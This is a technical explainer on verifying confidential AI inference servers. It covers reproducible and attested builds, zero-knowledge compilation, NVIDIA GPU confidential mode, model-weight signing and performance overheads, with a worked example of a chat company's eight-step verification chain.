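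Secret Network's newer software runs in CVMs and comes with instructions for checking it. The researchers reproduced its SEV-SNP measurement. On TDX, the launch measurement and one of the four runtime registers matched, but the other three didn't, and nobody has explained why.

Two other projects, SGX versions of the database MongoDB and the web server Nginx, create a new certificate during every build and include it in the measured program, so no two builds can match. The developers could avoid this by delivering the certificate after hardware attestation, as Trustee delivers the key to the chat company's weights.

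Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is software for running shared services without having to trust any single operator to run them honestly. The SGX version compiled without trouble but gave the wrong measurement. The measurement matched once the developers supplied the path of the directory where Microsoft's build machines had compiled it.

Version 6 runs on SEV-SNP, and the researchers reproduced it without help. According to Microsoft's *Reproducible Build*, each release now comes with a file listing the commit, the container image used for the build and the date of the package versions, plus a script that repeats the build. However, Azure's Confidential Ledger service still uses the SGX version.

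Gramine lets ordinary Linux programs run inside SGX. The researchers built version 1.8 on Ubuntu 22.04, following its documentation, but their measurement didn't match the official release's. That release had been built on a Debian 11 machine with particular library versions, compiler options and environment variables. Once the developers supplied these details, the researchers' rebuild matched. The developers of Ternoa, a blockchain project, couldn't supply such details because they no longer knew all the dependencies.

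For 11 of the 17 projects that never matched, the cause is still unknown. The researchers examined MobileCoin more closely and ruled out timestamps, build paths, the type of file system and compiler randomness, but did not find the cause. A failed rebuild is therefore poor evidence of an attack. This uncertainty also helps attackers, because a mismatch caused by a backdoor won't stand out when most rebuilds fail for innocent reasons. Teams that can't remove the differences could use an attested build, which doesn't depend on getting the same output twice.

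### Who does the rebuilding

One objection is that ordinary users never rebuild anything. Trail of Bits says that "hardly anyone verifies the builds" of SGX software. The only developer in the interviews who prioritizes reproducibility says customers like the idea until they learn what checking involves, and then settle for a checkbox.

Users can benefit from a rebuild that someone else does. Signal, the messaging app, uses an SGX enclave to check which of a user's contacts have accounts. The app contains the expected measurement and compares it with the server's evidence. If an outsider rebuilds the enclave and gets the same measurement, they have checked it for everyone with that version of the app. Trail of Bits tried this with an early version and failed because neither of the two sets of instructions worked. Wilde and colleagues succeeded with the current version, using only public documentation.

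One honest rebuilder may be enough to expose a bad release. If the rebuilder publishes the commit, the build instructions and the mismatch, anyone who doubts the report can repeat the work. A false report of a match is harder to catch because it gives nobody a reason to check. Users who rely on matches are therefore safer with several rebuilders independent of one another and of the company. According to *Reproducible Builds & Supply Chain Integrity*, StageX signs and publishes each artifact only after several maintainers have reproduced it on different hardware.

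Debian shows that rebuilding can work on a large scale. Its public rebuilding service tries to recreate the exact packages that users download. In May 2026, Debian began to keep new packages out of its next release if the service couldn't reproduce them, and to block updates that made a reproducible package unreproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers later added that maintainers could request exceptions. *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* (Borisov) reports that more than 98% of packages reproduced on every type of processor. The Go project also rebuilds its tools publicly every night, and *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) notes that at least one outsider, Andrew Ayer, checks them independently.

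These services could do part of the auditor's work. Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, originally compiled its whole TDX image from source with Yocto, and repeating that build took hours and hundreds of gigabytes of disk space. Flashbots' *Beyond Yocto* proposes assembling the image from Debian's ready-made packages instead, so that users who trust Debian's rebuild results can skip most of the work. Those users would also be trusting Debian's infrastructure. At the time of the post, the rebuilding service didn't keep enough history to verify the packages from a particular date.

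A developer of dstack, Phala's software for CVMs, replied that a full build of dstack takes about 30 minutes, and argued that when many users share one base image, people can concentrate their auditing on it. This also applies to Confidential Containers, because every customer can use the same guest image and one public rebuild would serve all of them. Image a97c, however, belongs to the chat company alone, so only the company's auditor or users have much reason to rebuild it.

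Somebody has to repeat the check for every release. If the company moves to version 2.1, the image and initdata digests change, and the auditor's result for 4be1 doesn't apply to the new server. Users' software should not send prompts until a rebuilder has published a match for the new values. Otherwise, the company could run a modified server until the check is finished.

This rule is awkward when the new version fixes a security flaw. One interviewed developer pointed out that publishing the source immediately for others to rebuild also shows attackers the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. The chat company runs all its own servers, so it could update them all first and publish the source immediately afterwards. Until a rebuilder had finished, users would have to either trust the company's word or go without the service.

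## Building software inside trusted hardware

Users who wait for an independent rebuild can't use the newest version straight away, and many builds never produce the same result twice. An attested build ("attestable build" in some papers) avoids both problems. The company builds image a97c once, inside a TEE, and the hardware signs evidence identifying the source used and the resulting artifact. Users can check this evidence as soon as the build finishes.

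### SLSA's draft track for build machines

SLSA's Build track assumes that the machine running the build is sound. Even with Build L3 provenance for a97c, a user can't tell whether the machine that compiled it started from a clean operating system.

SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft, addresses this assumption. It covers the build image, the template for each build machine. The image contains an operating system, preinstalled tools and the platform's program for running customers' build steps.

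| Level | Main requirement | Tampering it addresses | Still trusted, besides the control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuildEnv L1 | The build image has signed provenance, which the platform checks before use | Changes to the image on its way to the platform | The whole build platform and its cloud provider |
| BuildEnv L2 | The cloud provider's software measures each machine as it starts, and the platform checks the result | Changes to a machine while it starts or waits for a build | The cloud provider |
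| BuildEnv L3 | Hardware signs the measurements, including those of the provider's own software | Attacks by the provider's software or its administrators | The hardware, and anyone who can physically reach it |

From L2 upwards, the platform must also tie each measured machine to a particular build. Otherwise, it could check one machine and run the build on another. In practice, L3 requires the build to run in a CVM.

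At L3, users still depend on the platform's control plane to check the hardware evidence for them. Platforms may let users check it themselves, but they don't have to. The control plane may also be able to log in to a build machine remotely. An intruder who controlled the control plane could wait until a machine had passed its check, then install a tool like the one that altered Orion.

The Build Environment track is not part of SLSA version 1.2, and the SLSA project warns that the track's requirements are "subject to significant change". A proposed revision renames L2 and L3 and expands the account of the threats. In both the current draft and the revision, a possible L4 would check a machine's integrity while the build runs. Hugenroth and colleagues instead suggest adding a Build L4 to the Build track, with attested builds and reproducible builds as its two forms.

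### An attested build, step by step

The design by Hugenroth and colleagues treats the code host, the build service and the cloud provider as untrusted, and it gives the hardware evidence directly to users. For the chat company, a build would go like this:

1. A new commit triggers the build. A manager program on an ordinary server starts a fresh virtual machine in a TEE, using a public image with a known measurement.
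2. Inside the TEE, a small program named the Enclave Client starts a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code.
3. A build runner in the sandbox downloads the repository, including the build instructions, and computes the commit's digest, 4be1.
4. The Enclave Client stores 4be1 outside the sandbox and refuses to accept another value.
5. The company's build scripts run in the sandbox.
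6. The sandbox reports the artifact's digest, a97c.
7. The Enclave Client asks the hardware for evidence that contains the builder image's measurement, 4be1 and a97c.
8. The company publishes the evidence with the artifact, and the manager program enters it in a transparency log. The virtual machine then shuts down for good.

The untrusted server carries all the network traffic, so it could swap the source code during the download. The digest would then differ from 4be1, and users would reject the result.

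### Why the source digest comes first

Build scripts can run any code, and the hardware measures the virtual machine only when it starts. Suppose the runner computed the source digest at the end of the build. An attacker could ask the service to build mallory/server with a script that compiles the modified server and then replaces the source files with the chat company's public code. The runner would compute the digest of the public code and report 4be1, and the hardware would sign evidence linking 4be1 to e05b, the server that saves users' conversations.

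The Enclave Client prevents this by recording the digest of Mallory's commit before the script starts. The artifact's digest can safely come from the untrusted build because users compare it with the file they downloaded.

The protection also depends on isolating the script from the Enclave Client. The TEE separates the virtual machine from the host but doesn't separate programs inside the virtual machine from one another, so the sandbox has to do that. A script that escaped the sandbox could get the hardware to sign a false record. Hugenroth and colleagues would prefer hardware that could run one TEE inside another, because that would give stronger protection than a sandbox.

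The source digest covers everything in the repository, including any file that pins libraries by digest, but not anything else the build scripts download. If a script fetches the newest version of a library, or restores files from a shared cache, the evidence won't identify that code. An attested build of TanStack's packages could have used the poisoned cache and still produced genuine evidence. An independent rebuild would have exposed the difference. The sandbox can keep a signed log of the build's network traffic, which would help investigators.

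### What it costs to build this way

The prototype has fewer than 5,000 lines of code and works with GitHub Actions. A project typically has to change fewer than ten lines of its workflow file. The researchers used it to build the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible. None needed changes to its source code or build scripts.

The Debian packages show that an attested build requires little work from developers. The researchers didn't have to solve the packages' reproducibility problems, because an attested build doesn't have to produce the same output each time. It can create a new certificate on every run, as the SGX versions of MongoDB and Nginx do, or randomize a program's memory layout.

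The researchers tried two sandboxes: an ordinary container, and a hardened one, gVisor, which intercepts every request that the build makes to the operating system. These are the times for the compile step alone, in seconds, averaged over three runs:

| Project | Ordinary server | TEE with container | TEE with gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | 16.1 | 14.8 | 69.0 |
| iPXE (network boot software) | 52.9 | 48.6 | 196.4 |
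| Neovim (text editor) | 184.9 | 167.3 | 311.7 |
| Linux kernel, compiled with GCC | 272.6 | 279.4 | 533.8 |
| Clang | 3,211 | 3,784 | 4,749 |

Running all the builds in sequence took 1 hour 22 minutes on the ordinary server. It took 14% longer in the TEE with the container and 62% longer with gVisor, although the paper's introduction gives up to 68% for gVisor. Some packages slowed down much more with gVisor; iPXE took almost four times as long to compile, and XZ Utils more than four times. Some small builds were faster in the TEE with the container, probably because the TEE keeps all its files in memory.

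These totals leave out the time to start the TEE, which averaged 42 seconds. For XZ Utils, starting the TEE took more than twice as long as compiling the program. A build service could avoid this delay by starting machines in advance, as long as they hadn't yet downloaded any source code.

The 14% figure applies to an ordinary container, which is the weaker sandbox because it shares its operating-system kernel with the Enclave Client. A service that builds strangers' code would be wise to use gVisor, despite the longer builds.

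The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so its users still have to trust the cloud provider, which the design is meant to avoid. The researchers say that AMD and Intel hardware would work too, but they didn't measure build times on either.

### The formal model

Hugenroth and colleagues also modelled their protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. They considered four kinds of attack: changing the source code, changing files used or produced by the build, changing the builder's image, and passing off a copied repository as the original. Tamarin found an attack of each kind when they left the relevant check out of the model, and found none when they included it.

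This is useful evidence that the messages and checks fit together, but some of the proved properties are modest. One is that the digest matches the code whenever the commit digest check succeeds, which is close to restating the check. The model also assumes that the TEE works, and it covers the protocol, not the program code, so it couldn't reveal a bug in gVisor.

### Kettle

Kettle is an open-source build system from the company Confidential.ai. It writes ordinary SLSA provenance, which existing tools can read, and uses AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX to sign it. Each build runs in a new CVM. As Arko and Asad describe it, Kettle checks the project's dependencies against a lockfile, which lists every package's version and digest, then runs the build and records the result. It then asks the processor for evidence with this report data:

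report data = SHA-256(provenance) || nonce

The digest fills the first 32 bytes of the 64-byte field, and the nonce from whoever requested the build goes in the rest. The processor signs the report data, so Kettle needs no signing key of its own.

The provenance includes a single digest that covers every input. Kettle computes it with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes like the one dm-verity uses for a disk. Here is a simplified tree for the chat company's build, with invented digests:

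```
H(commit 4be1  || lockfile 6d20) = 77b4
H(library 18c7 || compiler f3a9) = c05e
H(77b4 || c05e)                  = 9e13  (root)
```

Changing any input changes the root, 9e13. The company could also prove that library 18c7 was part of the build by revealing only f3a9 and 77b4, from which a user can calculate c05e and then 9e13. Arko and Asad suggest this for companies that want to keep the rest of their dependencies private. But Kettle's provenance also lists every input's digest, and a user needs the whole document to recompute its SHA-256 digest. The company would have to remove that list from the provenance to hide its other dependencies.

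A user checks a Kettle build in three steps:

1. Verify the processor's signature on the evidence, look for the launch measurement on a list of accepted Kettle releases, and compare the nonce with the one in the build request.
2. Compute the SHA-256 digest of the provenance and compare it with the first 32 bytes of the report data.
3. Compute the digest of the downloaded artifact and compare it with the one in the provenance.

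A genuine Kettle build of mallory/server would pass all three steps, so users must still check that the provenance names chatco/server and commit 4be1. The nonce mainly helps whoever requested the build, because someone who downloads the image later has no independent way to know what the nonce should be.

Kettle identifies source code by Git's SHA-1 digests. SHA-1 is no longer safe, because researchers have created different files with the same digest. Kettle records one digest for the commit and another for its tree of files, and Arko and Asad argue that an attacker would have to forge both at once. Recording both helps less than they suggest, because Git calculates them from the digests of the individual files. Swapping one file for another with the same digest would leave the commit and tree digests unchanged. The paper also mentions a better solution, which is to hash every source file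 with a stronger function.

### What a malicious build script could do in Kettle

Kettle has no inner sandbox yet, although its developers plan to add one. A project's build scripts run in the same CVM as the program that writes the provenance. A script that had or gained administrator rights there could change the provenance before Kettle hashed it. It could also request evidence from the processor with arbitrary report data.

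The script could use this access to create provenance that links commit 4be1 to image e05b. The processor took the launch measurement before the script started, so the measurement would still be correct and all three verification steps would succeed. The attacker could run the genuine Kettle image on a rented AMD machine and give it a malicious project to build, without needing access to the chat company's repository or build machines.

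Arko and Asad say that the cryptographic chain holds without the planned protections, and that Kettle targets Build L3, partly because build scripts can't reach the processor's signing key. But a script doesn't need the key if it can get the processor to sign a false record. The paper's table of L3 requirements says that the user's build can't interfere with the provenance because Kettle's control program runs in a separate virtual machine, but elsewhere the paper says that Kettle writes the provenance inside the build's CVM. Until the sandbox exists, Kettle protects the provenance from builds much less effectively than it protects builds from the host.

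Network access is another gap. The paper describes Kettle as cutting off the network after it loads the inputs, but lists enforcing this in the kernel as future work. A script that could still reach the internet could bring in code that isn't in the lockfile.

Arko and Asad report no performance measurements, so Kettle's speed can't be compared with that of the Cambridge and Linz prototype by Hugenroth and colleagues.

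Another way to separate builds is to give each one a very small virtual machine. *Hardware-Attested Nix Builds* (Arni, 2025) describes how this was tried at garnix, a company that ran builds for users of the Nix package manager. Its first version put a whole Nix build server in a TEE, where a build that escaped Nix's sandbox could have interfered with others. The second version replaced the sandbox with a separate virtual machine for each build, containing little more than a kernel, the build script and its dependencies. This keeps builds apart, but Arni doesn't explain how the program that requests the evidence is protected from the build script running in the same virtual machine. The builds were slower and more expensive than ordinary ones. In May 2026, garnix announced that it was closing its service and releasing the code.

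### Who built the builder?

The evidence from an attested build identifies the builder by the measurement of its image. A user still has to know that this measurement belongs to an honest builder, and not to one that adds a backdoor to everything it compiles. The developers could produce the builder's image with another attested build, but then the user would have to ask who built the second builder, a regress known as the bootstrap problem.

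Automata's *TEE Compile*, an earlier system that runs builds in Nitro Enclaves, doesn't solve the problem of trusting the builder's image. According to its documentation, project owners should download the image "from a trusted source" and users should check that it is known to be trustworthy, but there is no explanation of how to check. Each programming language and compiler version has a different image, so a user may have to decide whether to trust several.

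A reproducible image solves the problem. If outsiders can build the image from public source code and get 6b8f, they don't have to trust whoever published it. The builder's developers only have to make this one image reproducible, and every project can then use it for builds that aren't themselves reproducible.

Hugenroth and colleagues recommend this approach for the first builder image but leave the work for later. Their own image is about 1.5 gigabytes, largely because it includes the compilers. Kettle's developers go further by making each release reproducible with StageX, the Linux distribution whose compilers are built up from a 190-byte program, and by publishing instructions for assembling the CVM image. A user can rebuild the image, confirm its launch measurement, and add it to a list of accepted builders, along with the oldest processor firmware version they will accept. Users can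 instead rely on a signed list from someone they trust.

Someone also has to read the builder's source code, because a matching rebuild doesn't show that the code is harmless.

### Builds on several vendors' hardware

Hugenroth and colleagues argue that attested builds are less exposed to hardware attacks than services that handle secrets. It doesn't matter if someone reads the memory during a build of public code, and an attacker who wants to change the result has to act while the build is running. But an attacker who extracts the processor's signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did on Intel machines, no longer has to act during the build.

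One defence is to repeat the build on hardware from several vendors. The chat company could build commit 4be1 on AMD, Intel and Arm machines, and users would accept image a97c only if the evidence from all three linked it to 4be1. Suppose AMD were dishonest, or someone had stolen an AMD key:

| Evidence from | Links 4be1 to | User's decision |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | e05b (false) | Reject, because the three results differ |
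| Intel | a97c | |
| Arm | a97c | |

An attacker would need false evidence from all three vendors to get users to accept e05b, so users are safe as long as one vendor's evidence is genuine, even if they don't know which one.

This only works if the build is reproducible, so the company would lose the main convenience of attested builds. It would still gain something over ordinary independent rebuilds, because hardware evidence identifies the processor and firmware behind each result. With ordinary rebuilds, users normally can't see what machines the rebuilders used, and several rebuilders might unknowingly share the same compromised processor firmware.

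Using several vendors protects users better against one dishonest vendor than against an attacker with physical access to machines of every type. Researchers have already forged evidence on both AMD and Intel servers. Arni recommends building on both AMD and Intel, with different cloud providers or with one machine on the company's premises, and accepting evidence only from machines that trusted organisations physically control. Machines from different vendors could also share a software weakness. If they all used a compiler with the same backdoor, they would all produce the same bad result.

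### Zero-knowledge compilation

A user doesn't have to trust any hardware vendor if the builder supplies a mathematical proof that the compiler ran correctly. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) built CosmicTurtle, which produces such a proof by running a compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that executes a program and produces a short proof of the result. The zkVM turns every instruction and memory access into equations, and the proof shows that the whole set has a valid solution. Checking the proof is faster than rerunning the compiler.

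The user and the builder first agree on a compiler, identified by a digest. The builder then compiles the source in the zkVM, which produces the output and a proof that the output came from that source and compiler. If anyone changes the source, compiler or output, the proof no longer verifies. Ron and Monperrus tested the system by substituting the compiler, altering the source, altering the output and reusing an old proof, and the verification program rejected every attempt.

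ChibiCC, an educational compiler of about 10,000 lines, successfully compiled 252 C programs, of which 200 were randomly generated and 52 were source files from the cryptography libraries OpenSSL and libsodium. It outputs assembly code, which other tools must still turn into a working program. A model server would need much larger compilers, including ones for GPU code, and tools to package the result.

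| | Independent rebuild | Attested build | Zero-knowledge compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the build be reproducible? | Yes | No, unless users want several vendors | No |
| What must users trust? | At least one rebuilder | The hardware, the builder's image and the sandbox | The mathematics, the zkVM software and the compiler |
| What have people built this way? | Most of Debian | Clang and the Linux kernel | Individual C source files |

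The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the computation they require. Hugenroth and colleagues describe them as relying on heavy and slow cryptography, and present trusted hardware as the more scalable choice. A bug in the zkVM could also let someone produce a passing proof of a compilation that never happened.

The bootstrap problem also remains. Ron and Monperrus suggest that the user and the builder can each compile the compiler from source and compare the results, which requires a reproducible build. They consider it more practical for the builder to send the user a compiled copy, but a user who accepts that copy without checking it could receive a valid proof that a malicious compiler ran as designed.

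## Checking a model server: code, weights and GPUs

A rebuild or an attested build can connect image a97c to commit 4be1, but the image is only part of the system that answers the chat company's users. After the container starts, the server loads weights from outside the image and runs most of its computation on a GPU, which has its own memory and firmware. Its answers also depend on the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) and on safety filters that block certain requests or replies.

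| Part of the server | How the evidence can cover it | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and their accompanying files | A loader in the image compares their digests with expected values | Anything the server loads later |
| GPU | A program in the CVM checks a report that the GPU signs | Flaws in the GPU's closed firmware |
| Python packages and GPU libraries | The image digest fixes every byte | Malicious code already in a package at build time |
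| System prompt and filter settings | They are in the image or the initdata | Settings that the server fetches while running |
| Safety filters | They run in the same CVM, with fixed code and weights | Filters on another machine |

Including settings in the evidence is easy at first but becomes awkward as they change. If the company stores the system prompt in the image, every edit produces a new image digest and new initdata, and the auditor has to approve both. Putting the prompt in the initdata avoids rebuilding the image but lets the host read the prompt. A company that edits its prompt every day might prefer to keep it in a database, but then the evidence doesn't show which prompt users get.

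### Confidential mode on NVIDIA GPUs

An ordinary GPU would undo much of a CVM's protection because the host could read the GPU's memory or read prompts on PCIe, the link between the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 was its first GPU with a confidential-computing mode, which works only with a CVM. NVIDIA has published few technical details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) uses NVIDIA's patents and recordings of what the GPU drivers do to reconstruct how the mode works.

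In this mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and nearly all of its control registers. The GPU and the driver inside the CVM agree on a shared secret and derive keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The CVM encrypts data before placing it in a buffer the host can see, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it.

The GPU runs only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign its attestation evidence.

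A verifier program in the CVM first checks the certificates for these keys. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one, and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificates have been revoked. Next, it requests a signed report with 64 measurement records and the driver and firmware versions. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. If they match, the CVM can switch the GPU to its ready state.

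A successful check shows that the GPU is genuine and has the firmware and configuration that NVIDIA expects. It doesn't identify the model or the programs that the GPU runs. The CVM supplies both, so a user has to rely on the CPU's evidence for them. NVIDIA writes the firmware, signs it and publishes the reference values. Outsiders can't rebuild the closed-source parts of the firmware, so they can't independently check that the reference values belong to harmless firmware.

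Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in how the CPU and GPU communicate. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the surrounding information readable. A host can use that information to follow the commands' progress, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The firewall still lets the host read 1,042 register fields whose purpose is mostly undocumented. The researchers couldn't assess transfers by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, because important parts are closed source. An auditor can pin a CUDA library by digest but, for the same reason, can't rebuild those parts from source.

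Chrapek, Copik and colleagues point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory. That memory is inside the GPU's package, where probing it would be difficult and could destroy the chip. The H100 also leaves NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, unprotected, so a model that needs several GPUs has to send the traffic between them through the CPU. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink.

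### Signed models and weight digests

Google (2025) describes a model as an "uninspectable collection of weights" that sometimes also contains arbitrary code. Someone who downloads a model is therefore unlikely to notice a change by looking at it.

OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, maintains a format for signing models. A single signature covers a list of files and their digests. The list can include the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which turns text into numbers for the model) and data sets. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first stable version of the signing tool in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025). Developers can sign with Sigstore, their own certificates or an ordinary key pair.

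A model's signature works much like build provenance. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool writes an in-toto statement whose subjects are pairs of file paths and digests, and puts it in a signed envelope. To verify a model, the user specifies the signer's expected identity and the service that confirms it, as shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

As with signed images, a valid signature shows only that the chat company released the weights. The company could sign both d302 and 70be, a version that behaves differently, so a user who wants the model the auditor evaluated needs the digest d302 from the audit report. The signature also doesn't record how the model was trained.

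Code inside the CVM then has to compare the digest with the files that the server loads, because users can't do this remotely.

### CORDE's serving stack

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that checks both the GPU and the model weights. CORDE runs an AI agent that can call outside services, and it logs any user data that it sends out. The researchers deployed it with Qwen3-32B on Microsoft's cloud in November 2026 or shortly before, using Confidential Containers, an AMD SEV-SNP machine and one H100.

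A single CVM holds three containers: the agent program, the model server vLLM, and a proxy that handles hardware attestation and encrypted connections. The initdata fixes each container's image digest, start command and mounts (the storage locations it can use).

vLLM starts only if a verifier confirms that the GPU is in its production confidential mode and that the GPU's evidence is valid. The system downloads the weights, tokenizer and configuration separately. A loader hashes these files and compares the hashes with digests stored in the container image, and vLLM can load the model only if they match.

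A user of CORDE checks the CPU's evidence and traces it through the initdata to the container images. Programs in those images check the GPU's evidence and hash the weights, so the user does neither directly. Somebody has to read those programs, because a measurement identifies a verifier but doesn't show whether it would accept every GPU.

The loader also has to protect the files between checking and loading them. If the weights are on a disk that the host controls, the host could replace them after the loader hashes them but before vLLM reads them. Copying the files into the CVM's memory before hashing them would prevent this. CORDE's containers keep temporary files in memory, but Shiina and colleagues don't specify where the weights are between hashing and loading.

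The researchers wrote a tool that checks how their agent program handles user data. They didn't apply it to vLLM, which they trust to keep users' requests separate and to communicate only within the service.

### OpenPcc

*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system for a machine with Intel TDX and one H100, which the researchers tested with Llama-3 8B on vLLM. Unlike CORDE, it shows users the result of the GPU check. The server sends evidence from the CPU and the GPU to Intel's verification service, which returns one signed token covering both. A gateway can store the token for up to five minutes, so most users don't have to wait for a new check.

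The user's software verifies Intel's signature on the token. It then checks the token's contents, including the GPU's model, whether debugging is off, and whether the GPU's measurements matched. Finally, it confirms that the report data covers the server's public key and encrypts the prompt for the holder of that key.

This design gives users more direct information about the GPU, but the prototype's checks have several gaps:

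- The client accepts Intel processors with the status "OutOfDate", so a host could keep using firmware with known flaws.
- The only CPU software measurement in the published list of client checks is MRTD, which here covers the virtual machine's firmware. Unless the client also checks the runtime registers, a host could combine the genuine firmware with a modified server.
- The design includes no comparison of the weights with an expected digest.
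- The server boots from a Debian image that outsiders can't yet reproduce, although *OpenPcc* gives the design full marks for reproducible builds in a comparison with other systems.

In the arrangement NVIDIA documents, Trustee can also check the CPU and GPU before it releases a secret. If the weights are encrypted, a server whose GPU fails the check can't get the decryption key.

Checking the CPU and GPU reports separately isn't enough. TEE.fail describes passing NVIDIA's check with evidence from a GPU in another computer. A verifier inside the CVM has an advantage because it requests evidence from the GPU that the driver is actually using. But this only helps if the CPU's evidence is genuine, since someone who can forge that evidence doesn't need to run the verifier.

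### What the protection costs

Published figures for the slowdown are hard to compare, because some include only the trusted hardware and others include only the extra checks.

Chrapek and colleagues isolated the hardware's effect on speed by running Llama2 7B on vLLM with an H100, in confidential and ordinary virtual machines of otherwise similar types. The confidential machine generated 4.4% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second, and the slowdown shrank as the GPU did more work at once.

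Small models can also run without a GPU, so users don't have to trust NVIDIA's firmware. On a single Intel processor, the same model ran 5.5% to 10.7% slower under TDX than directly on the machine. The GPU was much faster overall, but for small workloads the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested newer B200 GPUs with Intel TDX in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Both work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing software, including Kettle. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, once with the protection on and once with it off. The result depended heavily on the serving software. The standard version of SGLang, an alternative to vLLM, lost 34% to 39% of its speed when running Qwen3-8B. With a patched version running a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, the loss in the main test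 was too small to distinguish from noise.

Much of the avoidable loss comes from handing work to the GPU. Each handover takes about 12 microseconds longer because the command channel is encrypted. In a test with vLLM and Qwen3.5-9B, each step of generating text needed about 185 handovers:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured delay added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Grouping many operations into a single handover removes most of this delay. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that grouping doesn't remove.

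Loading weights is also slower with the protection on. In one comparison, data moved to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 with it off. At those speeds, a 15-gigabyte model would take about 4.3 seconds to transfer instead of 0.3. This delay occurs only when the server loads a model.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to produce signed evidence about operations on models. Its program took about 27 seconds to hash the inputs and outputs when running Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of it for the 15 gigabytes of weights. A server that checked its weights only at startup would spend this time once. In OpenPcc, obtaining a token that covers both processors took about two seconds, and checking it on the user's machine took 1.5 milliseconds.

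| Test | Hardware and model | Compared with | Cost included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, Llama2 7B | Ordinary virtual machine | TEE | 4.4% to 7.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s with TDX, MiniMax-M2.7 | Same machine, protection off | TEE | About 1.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s with TDX, MiniMax-M2.7 | Same machine, protection off | TEE | About 3% less output |
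| *OpenPcc* | H100 with TDX, Llama-3 8B | Same service, protection off | TEE and added checks | Median 6.73% longer wait for the first token, then 3.78% slower output |
| Shiina and colleagues | H100 with SEV-SNP, Qwen3-32B | Same agent, already in a TEE | CORDE's logging | 0.44% longer per task |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | H100 with TDX, Llama-3.1-8B | Same session, already in a TEE | Hashing and evidence | 29 seconds added to a 227-second session of 50 prompts |

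CORDE's 0.44% overhead excludes the overhead of confidential computing, because its baseline already ran in a CVM. Shiina and colleagues also didn't measure how long the GPU and weights checks take. Judging by the figures, the hardware adds a continuing overhead of a few percent on a well-configured server. The extra checks add perhaps half a minute to startup for a model of about 8 billion parameters, and more for larger models because they take longer to hash.

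### The whole chain for the chat server

Suppose the chat company follows CORDE's approach. Commit 4be1 contains the server, the system prompt, the GPU verifier and the loader. It also lists two weight digests: d302 for the main model and 5c19 (invented like the rest) for a smaller model that filters requests and replies. The auditor has read this commit and evaluated the service by running image a97c with those weights. A user's software can then rely on the following checks:

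1. **Review record.** The audit report must name the repository chatco/server and commit 4be1. The user trusts the auditor to have read the code carefully. If the company releases commit 9c02, which saves conversations, the user will find no audit for it.
2. **Provenance.** The record must have a valid signature and name GitHub's build platform, chatco/server, the release workflow and commit 4be1. The user trusts GitHub to have run and recorded the build honestly, and Sigstore to have certified the signer. An image from mallory/server fails because the repository is wrong.
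3. **Image digest.** The image must have the digest a97c, as listed in the provenance. This step relies on the hash function. It catches a registry operator who moves the tag v2.0 to e05b. An independent rebuild at this point would also reduce the user's dependence on GitHub.
4. **Initdata.** The auditor generates a policy that allows only a97c, with fixed start commands, mounts and environment variables, and gets the initdata digest 3f6d. The user trusts the auditor and the policy tool. If the company adds a start option that turns off the filter, the digest changes.
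5. **CPU evidence.** It must contain a fresh nonce, an acceptable firmware version, the boot measurement c416 and the initdata digest 3f6d. The user trusts the processor's maker, anyone with physical access to the machine, and whoever reproduced c416 from source. A host that uses the looser initdata 88a0 fails.
6. **Connection.** The evidence must cover the key that protects the user's connection. The user trusts the software in the CVM to keep the private key secret. An attacker who forwards genuine evidence while reading prompts on another machine fails because they don't have that key.
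7. **GPU.** The verifier in a97c checks the GPU before the server starts. The user trusts NVIDIA's hardware, firmware and reference values, as well as the auditor's reading of the verifier. A GPU with its confidential mode turned off fails.
8. **Weights.** The loader must find the digests d302 and 5c19. The user trusts the auditor to have confirmed that the server can't start with anything else. If the company substitutes 70be to save money, the loader rejects it.

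The auditor can do the first four steps once for each release. The user's software has to repeat steps 5 and 6 for new connections, although it can reuse a result for a short time. Programs inside the CVM do the last two steps each time the server starts.

All eight steps would still accept a malicious library that was already in a97c when the auditor approved it.

### What the auditor could conclude

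If every step passes, the auditor has good evidence that the server on this connection started with the model, filter and system prompt they evaluated. Whether it still uses them depends on what the code lets the server change while it runs.

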